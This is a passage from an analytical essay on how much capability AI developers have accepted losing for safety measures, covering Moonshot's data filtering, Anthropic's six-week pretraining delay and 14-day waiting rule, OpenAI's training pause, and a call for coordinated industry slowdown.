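The choice of examples also biases the argument. Companies adopt methods that improve their products whether or not anyone calls them safety measures, so the safety methods in wide use will tend to be the profitable ones. Their success is weak evidence about the methods companies have not adopted. Deleting virology from the training data, or adding noise to every training update, seems unlikely to make a chatbot better at its job. A developer has to decide how much capability it is willing to lose to restrictions like these.

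A restriction might still attract customers or staff even if it doesn't improve the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that after a few people do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

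Amodei is a chief executive with a stake in this account, and he concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". He also says that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### What developers have been willing to lose

Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a company under heavy competition will accept a measurable loss in capability. But most customers don't buy a model to carry out cyberattacks, and many more use it for ordinary programming, so it is unclear whether Moonshot would have accepted a similar loss there.

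In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and related work to projects such as alignment. In Leike's terms, the transfer is a development tax. The time-to-deployment tax would not include the delay, because it comes before pretraining.

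Running the delay formula backwards gives a rough estimate of this sacrifice. A six-week delay to its next model would set Anthropic back as much as losing 15% of its effective compute if g is 4, or 23% if g is 10. A company willing to wait six weeks for better alignment should therefore, in principle, be willing to give up roughly 18% of its effective compute for a restriction that improved safety as much. Most of the filters and tags described earlier seem to cause a smaller loss than that on general subjects.

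The comparison assumes that the whole six weeks is lost. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for post-training them anyway. In that case, the delay would have set Anthropic back much less. Another commenter thought a false claim would be serious enough that someone inside the company would expose it.

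The delay also seems to do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and got a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A company can therefore lose weeks in the market while barely slowing the technology. The delay can still be justified if the company uses the time to make its next model safer, which was the stated aim.

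A shorter delay that applies to every model can have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop further ones. Lifland reports that if the rule stayed in force the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

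Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

The same reasoning applies to restrictions on training. A restriction that slows a single model causes a temporary setback, but one that makes every model slightly worse at AI research also slows work on later models. The delay formula leaves out this feedback, so it probably understates the loss for a company that relies on its own models for research.

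Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted a shorter interruption, pausing training for two weeks and adding security controls after a hack involving Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed predictable ones that outsiders could verify.

Each of these companies chose a loss it could limit and reverse. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

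If such an agreement required every developer to filter the same virology or meet the same privacy standard, none would lose customers to a less careful rival, and even a large capability loss would leave their relative positions much the same. The agreement would have to cover Chinese developers too, because a restriction that set only the American companies back by six to twelve months could eliminate their entire lead.
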